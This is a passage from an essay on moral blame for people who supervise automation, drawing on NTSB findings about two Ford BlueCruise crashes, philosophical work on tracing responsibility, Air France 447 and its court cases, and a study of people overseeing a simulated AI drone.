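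The driver received warnings with a chime 29 and 8 seconds before impact. He must have been looking away for at least five seconds before each one, so he was looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view. After the second chime, he could have waited nearly six seconds, braked hard at 8 metres per second squared, and still missed the Honda.

The system stored his glances for the last five seconds:

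| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The NTSB gives two figures for how long he looked at the road. One passage describes the three glances as "totaling a maximum of 0.4 seconds", but they add up to 1.0 second. The longest glance lasted 0.4 seconds. The system took five readings a second, and his last glance appears in only one of them.

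The board also estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30, adding the four seconds in the table to five or eight seconds for each of the two warnings. But he must have looked away before the earlier warning, so the estimate covers the last 34 to 37 seconds. He may have looked away for longer, because nothing recorded his other glances.

Each of his looks at the screen in those last five seconds was shorter than the two-second maximum that federal guidelines recommend for using a screen in a car. The bigger problem was how briefly he looked at the road. People can recognise some hazards in less than half a second when they expect them. But in one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, where only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. A stationary car on a fast, quiet road is even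 harder to recognise, because it looks much like a moving one until the driver has watched it long enough to see it grow larger.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3.16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman's Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane, to help its driver. Both men died.

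A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in the woman's blood serum three and a half hours later. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to get the level in whole blood, 0.105, and then added what her body would have eliminated since the crash, assuming a rate of 0.01 to 0.025 an hour:

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired at 0.08. The board thought cannabis might have added to the effect. Prosecutors charged her with homicide by driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was pending, with no trial date. Her guilt is undecided, so any moral judgment of her here depends on the investigators' estimates being right.

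Speed reduced the time she had. The curve of the road allowed a view of the Elantra from 524 feet away. At 71 mph a car covers 104.1 feet a second, so 524 feet takes 5.0 seconds. At 45 mph it covers 66 feet a second, and the same distance takes 7.9 seconds. Part of this time has to go on braking, and a faster car needs more of it. With the same hard braking as before, the sums are:

| Speed | Elantra in view | Needed for braking | Left to notice and react |
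|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 5.0 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| 45 mph | 7.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

Speeding therefore cut her viewing time by less than half but her time to react by more than half. Even the three seconds may be an overestimate, because a car ahead of her swerved around the Elantra at the last moment. Her car's main recorder kept only two seconds of data, so investigators couldn't tell how long the other car had blocked her view.

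The car had warned her 26 seconds before impact to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the system classified her as looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a man in the same position in a parked Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time.

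### Tracing and the drunk driver

The standard example of tracing is a driver too drunk to react when a pedestrian steps into the road. He lacks control at that moment, yet nearly everyone blames him. Fischer and Ravizza, who understand control as responsiveness to reasons, trace the blame to his choice earlier that evening, while sober, to drink even though he was going to drive. Tracing works only if he had control over that choice and could foresee, at least roughly, what it could lead to.

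The Philadelphia crash resembles this example, but we don't know whether the driver, when she started drinking, knew that she would drive home. If she did, we can trace the blame back to a choice she made sober, about a danger every adult knows. If she meant to stay the night and changed her mind at three in the morning, she was already drunk when she decided to drive. We would then have to blame her for drinking without making sure she couldn't drive afterwards, which seems a lesser fault.

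But we may not need to go back that far. Most people with that much alcohol in their blood still know they have been drinking and can decide not to drive. If she was one of them, she had enough control to deserve blame for setting off, and the alcohol would matter mainly because it explains why she then reacted so badly.

She told police that the car was in "auto drive". Partial automation depends on a driver who can take over immediately, and alcohol makes people slower to do that. Someone who believes that the car does the driving may honestly think that alcohol matters less, but that is a poor excuse. Taking a taxi would have been a much better choice.

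### Jeff the jerk

Tracing is harder when the earlier choice was made years ago. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, an unhappy fifteen-year-old who notices that girls seem to like jerks and sets out to become one. Eventually, being a jerk becomes second nature. Years later, as a manager, he has to lay people off and does it cruelly, without a thought. We blame him, but if his cruelty is now automatic, we have to trace the blame to the choice he made at fifteen, when he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off.

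Vargas thinks such cases are common, because many of our habits and traits come from choices whose results we couldn't have foreseen. If he is right, we must either excuse many people we now blame or explain their responsibility in some other way.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the result in too much detail. Young Jeff only needed to foresee that he would treat people badly if he became a jerk, which any fifteen-year-old could have worked out. He didn't need to foresee the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini also point out that people in such cases may still have control when they act, in which case tracing is unnecessary.

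The reply works well for Jeff, because being a jerk consists in treating people badly. In other cases, it is less clear how general the description of what the person foresaw can be. Anyone who buys a car can foresee being distracted at the wheel one day, but that can't make them blameworthy for every later distraction. Fischer and Tognazzini could answer that buying a car is reasonable despite this risk, whereas becoming a jerk is not. That seems right, but it means that foresight alone doesn't make the earlier choice blameworthy. The choice must also have been bad, given what the person could foresee.

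### How attention changes with use

Jeff decided to become a jerk, but a driver whose attention fades over months of uneventful driving may never have decided to become inattentive. Before asking whether we can blame such drivers, we should ask how well the evidence supports the idea that attention fades this way.

Drivers do more non-driving activities when partial automation is on. The NTSB cites field studies by Ian Reagan and colleagues, published in 2021 and 2025, in which drivers handled phones and in-car screens more than they did when driving by hand. Other on-road studies found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road both got longer. The 2025 study followed three groups of drivers for four weeks and found that newer systems that could steer for longer without interruption led to considerably more non-driving activity than older systems from the same carmaker.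 This looks like Bainbridge's irony again, since drivers supervise the better system less.

Drivers also learn how the warnings work. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied drivers using a system that requires hands on the wheel, and found that they received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy called the results "extremely concerning" because drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in which they could do other things. This evidence of change over time suggests that a warning system can train drivers to avoid warnings without training them to watch the road.

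In a 2024 survey that the NTSB also cites, owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. The share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one make to 52 percent for another. A gap this large suggests that a system's design and marketing affect what its owners believe, though drivers of different makes may also differ in other ways.

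These studies are weaker evidence about what happens over many months. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they probably choose easy roads, where they would look around more anyway. A four-week trial can show how people adapt to a new car but not what they do after a year or two.

We know even less about the San Antonio driver. He had bought the car new, and it had covered 11,970 miles. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on the automation. It based this partly on his repeatedly looking away even though he seemed to understand the system. That is plausible, but people also stare at maps in cars with no automation. To show that his attention had faded, we would need to compare his glances in the first month of ownership with those in the last.

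### Looking for the earlier choice

Suppose, then, that another driver's attention did fade, and that we have the records to prove it. In the first week, she never looks away from the road for more than one second. Every week after that, her longest look away grows by 3 percent. After a year it is:

1.0 × 1.03⁵² = 4.7 seconds

At 75 mph, she now travels more than 500 feet without looking at the road. The weekly change was never more than about 0.14 seconds, too small for her to notice. She never received a warning, because 4.7 seconds is below the five-second threshold.

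Buying the car is a poor candidate for the earlier choice to which we could trace blame. It is legal and popular, and the San Antonio driver's car came with three years of free BlueCruise. According to Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Ford's customers took five years to drive a billion miles hands-free, and a Ford manager was pleased that BlueCruise was becoming a "daily-use tool". A buyer could foresee that she would sometimes be distracted, but not that she would gradually start looking away for almost five seconds at a time.

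Some people can foresee that they will get distracted. Homendy said that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane-centring: "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted." If she used it anyway and then hit someone while distracted, we could trace the blame to that decision. But she runs an agency that has investigated these crashes for ten years. We can't expect the same foresight from ordinary owners, many of whom believe the automation makes it safer to do other things.

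The weekly changes are no better, since each was tiny and she was aware of none of them. Fifty-two blameless changes do not add up to a choice. Tracing works only if, at some point during the year, she got evidence that her attention was slipping. She might arrive home one evening and realise that she remembers nothing of the last ten miles, or her passenger might tell her to look up. If she carries on as before after that, she is taking a risk that she could have foreseen.

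The San Antonio driver received such evidence twice in the last half-minute. He must have looked up each time, because neither warning escalated to the more urgent ones that follow when a driver doesn't respond. He could evidently still respond to a reason to watch the road, but he went back to the map. We therefore don't need to trace his blame through two years of driving, because he had enough control eight seconds before the crash. He could have watched the road for a few seconds before checking the directions again.

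How much blame he deserves is a separate question. Finding a charging station is a legitimate part of a journey in an electric car, and he was glancing at a map, not watching television. But he had just had two warnings about his attention in 21 seconds, and checking the map was not urgent enough to justify ignoring them.

### What warnings make foreseeable

Ford can argue that it told both drivers everything they needed to know. The Mach-E's manual says, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, a general warning like this may be enough, because a driver who has read it can foresee that looking away could end in a crash.

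A driver hardly needs a manual to know this, but the manual was less informative about what a driver couldn't work out alone. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car, making the car brake for no reason. The manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but according to the NTSB it doesn't mention this limit. It also doesn't say that the car's automatic emergency braking may not respond to stationary vehicles, although Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the braking to work in conditions like those of the two crashes.

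The board concluded that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities played no part in either crash. That seems too strong. The San Antonio driver may have known how to operate BlueCruise very well without knowing that at 75 mph it would not respond to a stationary car. His experience would probably not have taught him this, because a person can drive 12,000 miles without meeting a stationary car in a fast lane at night. He would have seen his car slow smoothly for moving traffic hundreds of times, and he could naturally have expected it to do the same for a stopped car.

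This ignorance reduces his blame somewhat, because he took a bigger risk than he could have known. But the instruction to keep watching also covers limits the driver doesn't know about, which is why drivers have to watch the road even when they can't think of anything that might go wrong.

Warnings from the car can be better than a manual at making danger foreseeable, because they come at the right moment and concern what the driver is doing. They lose much of this value if they come too often. At the rate in Mueller's study, a driver would receive about 3,750 warnings in 12,000 miles. After the first thousand had passed without harm, most people would probably take the next one as a request to touch the wheel rather than a sign of danger. A warning to watch the road, like the ones in San Antonio, is harder to misread, because the action that stops it is also the safe response.

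Drivers can still learn about their habits from frequent warnings. Someone who has had fifty this month can foresee more next month. Ford was in an even better position to see the pattern, because it collected data on these warnings from a random sample of its cars. It could have used that data to find out how often its customers stopped watching the road, while each customer knew at most about their own driving.

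### A monitoring system that rated both drivers attentive

The San Antonio driver's system rated him attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence, although he spent four of them looking at the screen. The system measured only unbroken looks away from the road, so a driver could repeatedly look at the road for 0.2 seconds and away for 4.9, and complete a whole trip without a warning while watching the road about 4 percent of the time.

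Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, uses stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

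A system that met these criteria would probably have kept warning the San Antonio driver until he looked at the road properly. The NTSB recommended that Ford make similar changes. It also noted that Ford's camera improved on systems that check only whether the driver is turning the wheel. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, one such system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was in use.

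Neither driver saw the rating itself. They simply got no alert, and when a system is supposed to detect inattention, a driver can easily take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. He may also reason that Ford's engineers chose five seconds and know more than he does about how long it is safe to look away. This is a fair point in his favour, and it makes the designers partly responsible for what he believed.

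The point has limits, though, because the San Antonio driver could have checked where he was looking at any moment without a camera, whereas pilots whose instruments display the wrong speed may have no other way to learn their speed. The silence, which came only seconds after a chime, could mislead the driver about how dangerous his glances were, but not about the fact that he was reading a map.

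In Philadelphia, the excuse depends on why the driver was holding the phone where she was, if it was a phone. The NTSB thought she had probably held it there to avoid warnings. If so, she can't say that the silence reassured her, any more than someone who covers a smoke alarm can say that they heard no alarm. But the evidence for this is one picture and an earlier warning, and the top of the wheel is also a convenient place to hold a phone. If she didn't know that holding it there prevented warnings, the silence may have misled her too, although the risk of looking at a phone at 72 mph was obvious without a warning.

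Better cameras won't solve the whole problem, because a driver can look attentive to any camera without believing they have to act. The NTSB cites an experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) in which some drivers had their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel but failed to act because they expected the car to deal with it.

### Doing without tracing

Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary even for the drunk driver. Matt King argues in *Traction without Tracing* (2014) that we can treat the driver like any other reckless person. Someone who throws bricks off a roof has no control over them once they leave his hand, but we don't need a special principle to blame him when one hits a passer-by. He took an unjustified risk while he had control, and the injury resulted from it. Likewise, we can blame the drunk driver for taking the risk of driving drunk and for the death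 that resulted. We don't also have to blame him for failing to brake, as if he had been able to.

Craig Agule reaches a similar conclusion in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016). He thinks theories based on reasons-responsiveness should not add a rule that makes people blameworthy for what they do after losing the capacity to respond to reasons. We can blame them for what they did while they still had that capacity, such as drinking with the car keys in their pocket.

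Defenders of tracing can object that this leaves out blame for the later act itself. If a drunk man insults his friend's wife, she resents the insult, and it would be odd to tell her that she may resent only the drinking. This is a good objection when the later act is a wrong of its own, but it matters less for supervisors of automation, whose later failure is usually an omission. A driver's failure to brake is only the way the earlier risk led to harm, and it doesn't express contempt for anyone, so we lose little if we blame the driver for the risk and its result.

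King's and Agule's approach also has a practical advantage. People who trace blame start from a lapse that already looks blameworthy and search the past for a choice that could justify the blame. After a death, they may be tempted to accept almost any choice, such as buying the car or skipping a chapter of the manual. If we instead ask what the driver did wrong while able to do better, we are more likely to accept that the answer is nothing, or nothing serious. A careful defender of tracing would reach the same verdict, because the earlier choice must still be bad and have foreseeable results, but many people who trace blame after an accident are not that careful.

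Both approaches may let too many people off. It seems wrong for the woman whose looks away grew by 3 percent a week to escape blame merely because she became a dangerous driver gradually. But we can judge what she does now without asking how she came to do it. She can still lift her eyes at will, so she hasn't lost control as a very drunk driver has, but she no longer senses that looking away for 4.7 seconds is dangerous. If we think people can be to blame for risks they should have noticed, as defenders of blame for negligence do, we can blame her directly. We should blame her less than a driver who looks away for just as long after fifty warnings, because each warning gave him a chance to notice the danger and her system gave no warnings all year.

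## Air France 447: who must keep manual skill alive?

Automation can weaken a supervisor's skill as well as their attention. A driver who has stopped watching the road can still look up, but a pilot who has lost the skill of flying by hand can't regain it in the minute after the autopilot disconnects. If the pilot deserves blame for that loss, it must be for something earlier, such as not practising, but airlines control most of a pilot's chances to practise. French courts have spent years on a version of this problem, after Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard.

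### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the seabed two years later.

At five seconds past 2.10, the speed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called "alternate law". An Airbus's computers normally stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, but in alternate law they don't.

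The aircraft was still flying at a safe speed. If the co-pilot who was flying had kept the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, it would probably have stayed at one until the readings came back. Instead, he moved his stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, to stop the aircraft rolling, and he also pulled back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings, noticed they were climbing, and told him several times to descend. The flying co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat. The speed on the left display was correct again after 29 seconds, and for a moment the aircraft was nearly under control.

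Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on and stayed on for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot selected full thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

By the time the captain returned, a minute and 37 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speeds had become so low that the computers treated them as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. It stopped when he wrongly raised the nose. None of the three pilots worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

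The BEA listed the faulty speed readings first among the causes, followed by the control inputs, the crew's failure to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall. The crew lacked understanding more than time, since they had four minutes and 23 seconds, much longer than the seven seconds of a typical takeover experiment.

### What the crew had practised

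The captain had some relevant training, most of it old. At a previous airline, he had practised a stall at 33,000 feet in an A300 simulator, and in 1997 he had practised with unreliable speed readings in an A320 simulator, in a session that also covered flight at 35,000 feet. He did another exercise with unreliable readings in the 2008–2009 training season. Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026) is too broad in stating that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, but this was true of the two co-pilots, who were alone in the cockpit when the speed readings failed.

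The co-pilot in the left seat had 6,547 flight hours, 4,479 of them on this type of aircraft. In the previous six months he had flown 204 hours, with 11 take-offs and 9 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each of these, which is only a guess, then he spent

20 × 5 = 100 minutes

out of 12,240 actually flying the aircraft, or about 0.8 percent of the time. He also had duties at the airline's operations centre that spring and had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio to regain the recent experience that his licence required. He had kept up the practice that the rules counted, but take-offs and landings teach a pilot little about cruising altitude, where the air is thin, the controls respond differently, and the aircraft has less margin between flying too slowly and too fast.

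He also could not have practised there on an ordinary flight. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners may pass as close as 1,000 feet above or below one another, so the rules generally require automatic altitude control in level cruise. So the co-pilots lacked this skill because they had never properly learned it, not because they had let it go rusty, and they could have learned it only in a simulator. Ishara (2026), in *After 17 Years and Two Trials, a Paris Court Has Finally Found*, reports that Air France's representative said the company had the means to give such training but had believed it unnecessary.

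### How manual skill fades

For skills that pilots have already learned, recent practice matters more than long experience. In *The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots* (2010), Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had 66 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator by hand. How well they flew depended more on their recent hand-flying than on the total over their careers.

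Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found much the same in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments, and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, who may land several times a day. The type of route predicted accuracy better than rank did. The pilots had not been assigned to their routes at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, though, because long-haul pilots tend to have more flying hours.

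For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

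The two simulator studies don't necessarily conflict. A long-haul pilot can drift further from the ideal path than a short-haul colleague and still land safely, and 16 pilots are too few to reveal small differences. On flight 447, the violent side-to-side inputs were a handling problem, but the crew's fatal difficulty was working out which instruments to believe and what the aircraft was doing, which is the kind of difficulty Casner's pilots had.

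Training can also fail because pilots know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots stalls and other emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency arrived in the form familiar from training, but more slowly and erratically when it surprised them. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall, and surprise made them worse at following the recovery procedure. In a second experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable problems handled a new surprise better than pilots who had practised the same problems in a predictable order. An airline whose pilots have all passed a stall exercise may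 therefore know little about how they would handle an unexpected stall.

Regulators now put much of the duty on airlines. In 2013, the FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when suitable, for example when they are not busy and are below the altitudes that call for automatic control. Its 2022 circular *Flightpath Management* advises that airlines should train pilots to fly by hand and let them use that skill. Both documents are advisory, but the FAA has binding rules on training for situations that pilots can't practise with passengers aboard. Since 2019, these rules have required American airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. According to Fear of Landing, pilots now train for unreliable speeds at high altitude as standard.

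### Whose job is it to practise?

A professional who knows that a skill fades has some duty to keep it up. Where her airline permits it, a pilot can switch off the autopilot on a clear day with light traffic and fly the approach herself. Her colleague then has to monitor her more closely, so she should choose carefully when to do it. But if she never does it because the autopilot is less trouble, and years later she lands badly in a crosswind, she is partly to blame, because she knew her skill would fade and had hundreds of chances to prevent it. Tracing her blame back to those earlier choices works well, better than it did for the driver whose attention faded without her noticing.

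Pilots have this duty only so far as they have the opportunity to practise. If the airline forbids hand-flying on passenger flights, or presses its pilots to use as much automation as possible, as Asiana did, a pilot can hardly deserve blame for doing as she is told. Pilots also can't practise stalls with passengers on board. They depend on the simulator for such skills, and the airline decides what they do there and how often. Air France used its control over training well in at least one case. When the captain of flight 447 failed a check flight at the end of his A330 training in January 2007, the airline gave him more training, and he passed a month later.

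Pilots must judge for themselves whether they are fit to fly when they have a fever or haven't slept, since they may be the only ones who know. An airline might argue that they are also responsible for noticing gaps in their training, but this is much less convincing when every pilot has the same gap. Fear of Landing counts nine incidents of unreliable speed readings at high altitude on Air France's long-haul Airbuses between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of which set off stall warnings. The airline had reports of all nine, so it was better placed to notice the problem than a pilot who might meet one such incident in a career.

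A pilot who can't practise a skill may still have a duty to report the gap if she knows about it, or ought to, and if reporting it might help. Air France crews had already reported those nine incidents. Another pilot's report that she hadn't been trained for such incidents would have been useful, but it seems harsh to blame the pilots of flight 447 for not sending one when the company had responded poorly to the earlier reports.

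Refusing to fly is much more demanding for a pilot, and whether she must do it depends largely on whether she alone has the gap in skill. Suppose a first officer panicked in his last stall exercise and a lenient examiner passed him anyway. He knows about this weakness and the airline doesn't. He should ask for more simulator time and, if the airline refuses, he should refuse to fly until he gets it, even if that harms his career. If he keeps flying and later panics in a real stall, the lack of simulator time is a poor excuse. But when every pilot in the fleet has the same gap, the airline can only replace a pilot who refuses with someone equally unprepared. She would have to refuse only if the danger were so great that nobody should fly.

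Pilots acting together can sometimes get changes that one pilot could not. A few days after the crash, a small French pilots' union called Alter urged its members to refuse to fly A330s and A340s until Air France had replaced at least two of the three probes on each aircraft, and the airline promised pilots that it would. This suggests that collective refusal can work, but pilots still depend heavily on what others tell them. Air France was fitting a newer model of probe, and Airbus had already told the airline that this model probably wouldn't help much against ice crystals. According to Fear of Landing, Airbus had not mentioned that a different maker's probe would.

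### Acquittal and conviction

In 2019 the investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against the companies. They called the crew's loss of control the direct cause of the crash, Euronews (2019) reported, and pointed out that other crews had kept control in similar situations. The Paris appeal court reversed the dismissal in 2021 and ordered a trial. At the trial, even the prosecutors eventually asked for the charges to be dropped. An Air France representative, a former test pilot, told the court that the crew's reaction remained largely "a mystery", according to DW's *France*.

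On 17 April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways and Air France in two (Daily Sabah, *Airbus, Air France acquitted of manslaughter for Rio-Paris crash*), but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between these faults and the accident (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The companies remained liable for civil damages (CNN, 2023).

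Prosecutors appealed, and the appeal court heard the evidence again in the autumn of 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to a summary by Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) and other news reports.

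*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists the faults behind the appeal court's decision. The court found that Airbus had not designed a cockpit message to tell pilots in the first seconds what had failed. Airbus had also not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, although, according to the court's experts, the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It had rated the loss of speed readings as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to inform airlines. Air France had given its crews no suitable training for the situation and had made poor use of their reports from 2008 and 2009.

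Both courts thought that the companies had been negligent, and they disagreed mostly about causation. The experiments on surprise suggest that good training would have improved the crew's chances of saving the aircraft, but no experiment could show that it would have been enough. The appeal court made a slightly different finding, that each fault contributed "indirectly but certainly" to creating the situation that made the deaths possible. One can be certain that a company sent an unprepared crew into a known hazard without being certain that a prepared crew would have survived it. Whether this is enough for manslaughter is a legal question, but it is enough for moral blame, because a company that skips training endangers its passengers whether or not an accident follows.

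The convictions aren't final. On the day of the verdict, Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation in its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), objecting that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' earlier submissions and the decisions of 2019 and 2023. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The Court of Cassation reviews the law, not the facts, and can uphold the ruling, annul it or send the case back, as Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* explains. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial was possible.

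### Can anything be held against the crew?

The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them" and that they had gone as far as their abilities allowed, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The court did not rule out pilot error, but it reasoned that the trial court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, and that the companies had not prepared them for an "extremely complex failure".

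This reasoning refutes the companies' argument that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause, but it doesn't show that the pilots were blameless. They were dead and had not been charged, and the court could have convicted both companies without addressing what the pilots deserved. "Solely and entirely responsible" may be a fair description of who is legally responsible for the deaths and still be wrong about moral blame. The main French pilots' union made a weaker claim than the judge did, calling it unacceptable to place sole responsibility on the pilots while ignoring the failures around them (SNPL, 2026).

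The best argument for clearing the crew is that they lacked both control and knowledge through no fault of their own. The co-pilots were hand-flying an aircraft that had just lost its usual protection against stalling, at an altitude where they had never learned to fly by hand. Their response, full thrust with the nose up, resembles the drill pilots used to learn for stall warnings near the ground, where the aim was to lose as little height as possible. Once the stall warning began to stop and start at the wrong times, the crew had good reason to doubt it. Madeleine Elish uses this crash to illustrate the "moral crumple zone", her term for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

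A pilot doesn't need high-altitude training to know to keep an aircraft level. The other co-pilot saw within seconds that they were climbing and said so, and the co-pilot flying lowered the nose, so he could evidently respond to reasons. He then raised it again while a warning repeated the word "stall". Fear of Landing cites 36 documented cases in which Airbus attributed serious speed problems to ice in at least two probes, and no other aircraft was lost. Some of those crews may have had daylight, smoother air or a shorter failure, so their record doesn't prove that this crew could have done as well. But without further evidence, it makes it hard to accept that nobody could expect more of them. The judge's remark that they tried everything doesn't settle this either, since people can try very hard and still overlook something they could have noticed.

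The three men should also be judged separately. When the captain came back, the aircraft had already stalled, and the stall warning stopped almost as he arrived. Less than a minute before impact, the co-pilot flying mentioned that he had been pulling back on the stick for some time, which the captain could not easily have seen. The captain can hardly be blamed for those minutes, though one could ask whether he should have gone to rest just before a stretch of bad weather. The co-pilot in the left seat noticed the climb, called for help and at one point took control, but his colleague took it back almost at once without either of them saying so. He could have insisted on keeping control, but failing to do so is a small fault in someone who was trying to read a list of failures, watch another pilot's flying and summon the captain, all within a minute.

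The co-pilot who was flying acted almost by reflex in the first ten seconds, like a driver who swerves when startled by a takeover request. It is fairer to blame him for what he did next, after his colleague had told him to descend and the speed reading on the left-hand display had returned. Even then he was frightened, in the dark, and had no practice to draw on. He seems to deserve a little blame, but far less than the companies, whose staff had months in an office to think about the same failure.

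## Overseeing an AI system whose reasoning is hidden

The pilots of flight 447 had four minutes and working controls, but they couldn't work out what their aircraft was doing. People who oversee AI systems can be in a similar position in routine work. They can see the system's recommendation and usually overrule it, but they can't see how the system reached it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when an AI system narrows their choices in this way.

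### Ten drone flights

In the experiment, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone online. Each watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying by itself, with readings such as its battery level and the wind speed. After 30 seconds, an alarm signalled a problem, such as a broken camera or a tree in the way. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. The participant then had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

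One group could pick any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions, leaving four, two or one. The participants saw which actions the system had ruled out, but not how it had evaluated them. On each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a crash to judge. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

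People who had only one action felt less responsible than people in the other groups. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have prevented, foreseen or understood it. They had been much more accurate on the first nine flights, as would be expected when the only available button was the right one. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt or how accurate they were.

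The tests that Faas and colleagues used replace each answer with its rank among all the answers. Dividing a test statistic by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranks that the number of actions accounts for:

| What the researchers measured | Test statistic | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first nine flights | 128.88 | 47% |
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
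| Having caused the crash | 58.58 | 21% |
| Knowledge | 18.56 | 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

The effect on how much people felt they knew is small but odd, because all the groups had watched the same videos and readings. Perhaps people with one button stopped studying the readings because they had nothing to decide. That would be sensible after nine flights on which the button had always worked, but it would make them bad at noticing when the button was wrong.

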